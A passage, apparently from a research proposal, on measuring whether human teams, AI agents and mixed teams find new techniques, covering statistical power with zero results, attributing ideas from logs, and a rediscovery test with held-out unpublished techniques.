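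The teams in the study could easily find no new techniques. If each of the 20 teams in a group had a 5% chance of finding one, there would be a 36% chance that they all failed, so a score of zero wouldn't prove that the group lacked the ability. The organisers should therefore also compare the highest level of novelty each team reached. For mixed teams, analysts who hadn't seen the ratings would use the logs to identify whether a person or an agent first proposed the idea behind each discovery.

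A separate rediscovery test would provide more data. Researchers outside the study would contribute ten unpublished techniques, and the organisers would write the questions and test them on other experts beforehand to make sure the questions didn't give away the answers. An agent could attempt each question 59 times without remembering its earlier attempts. A person can't do that, so the human success rate would have to come from many people attempting each question once. Afterwards, the organisers could publish five techniques so others could check the questions and marking, and keep the other five secret for testing later models.
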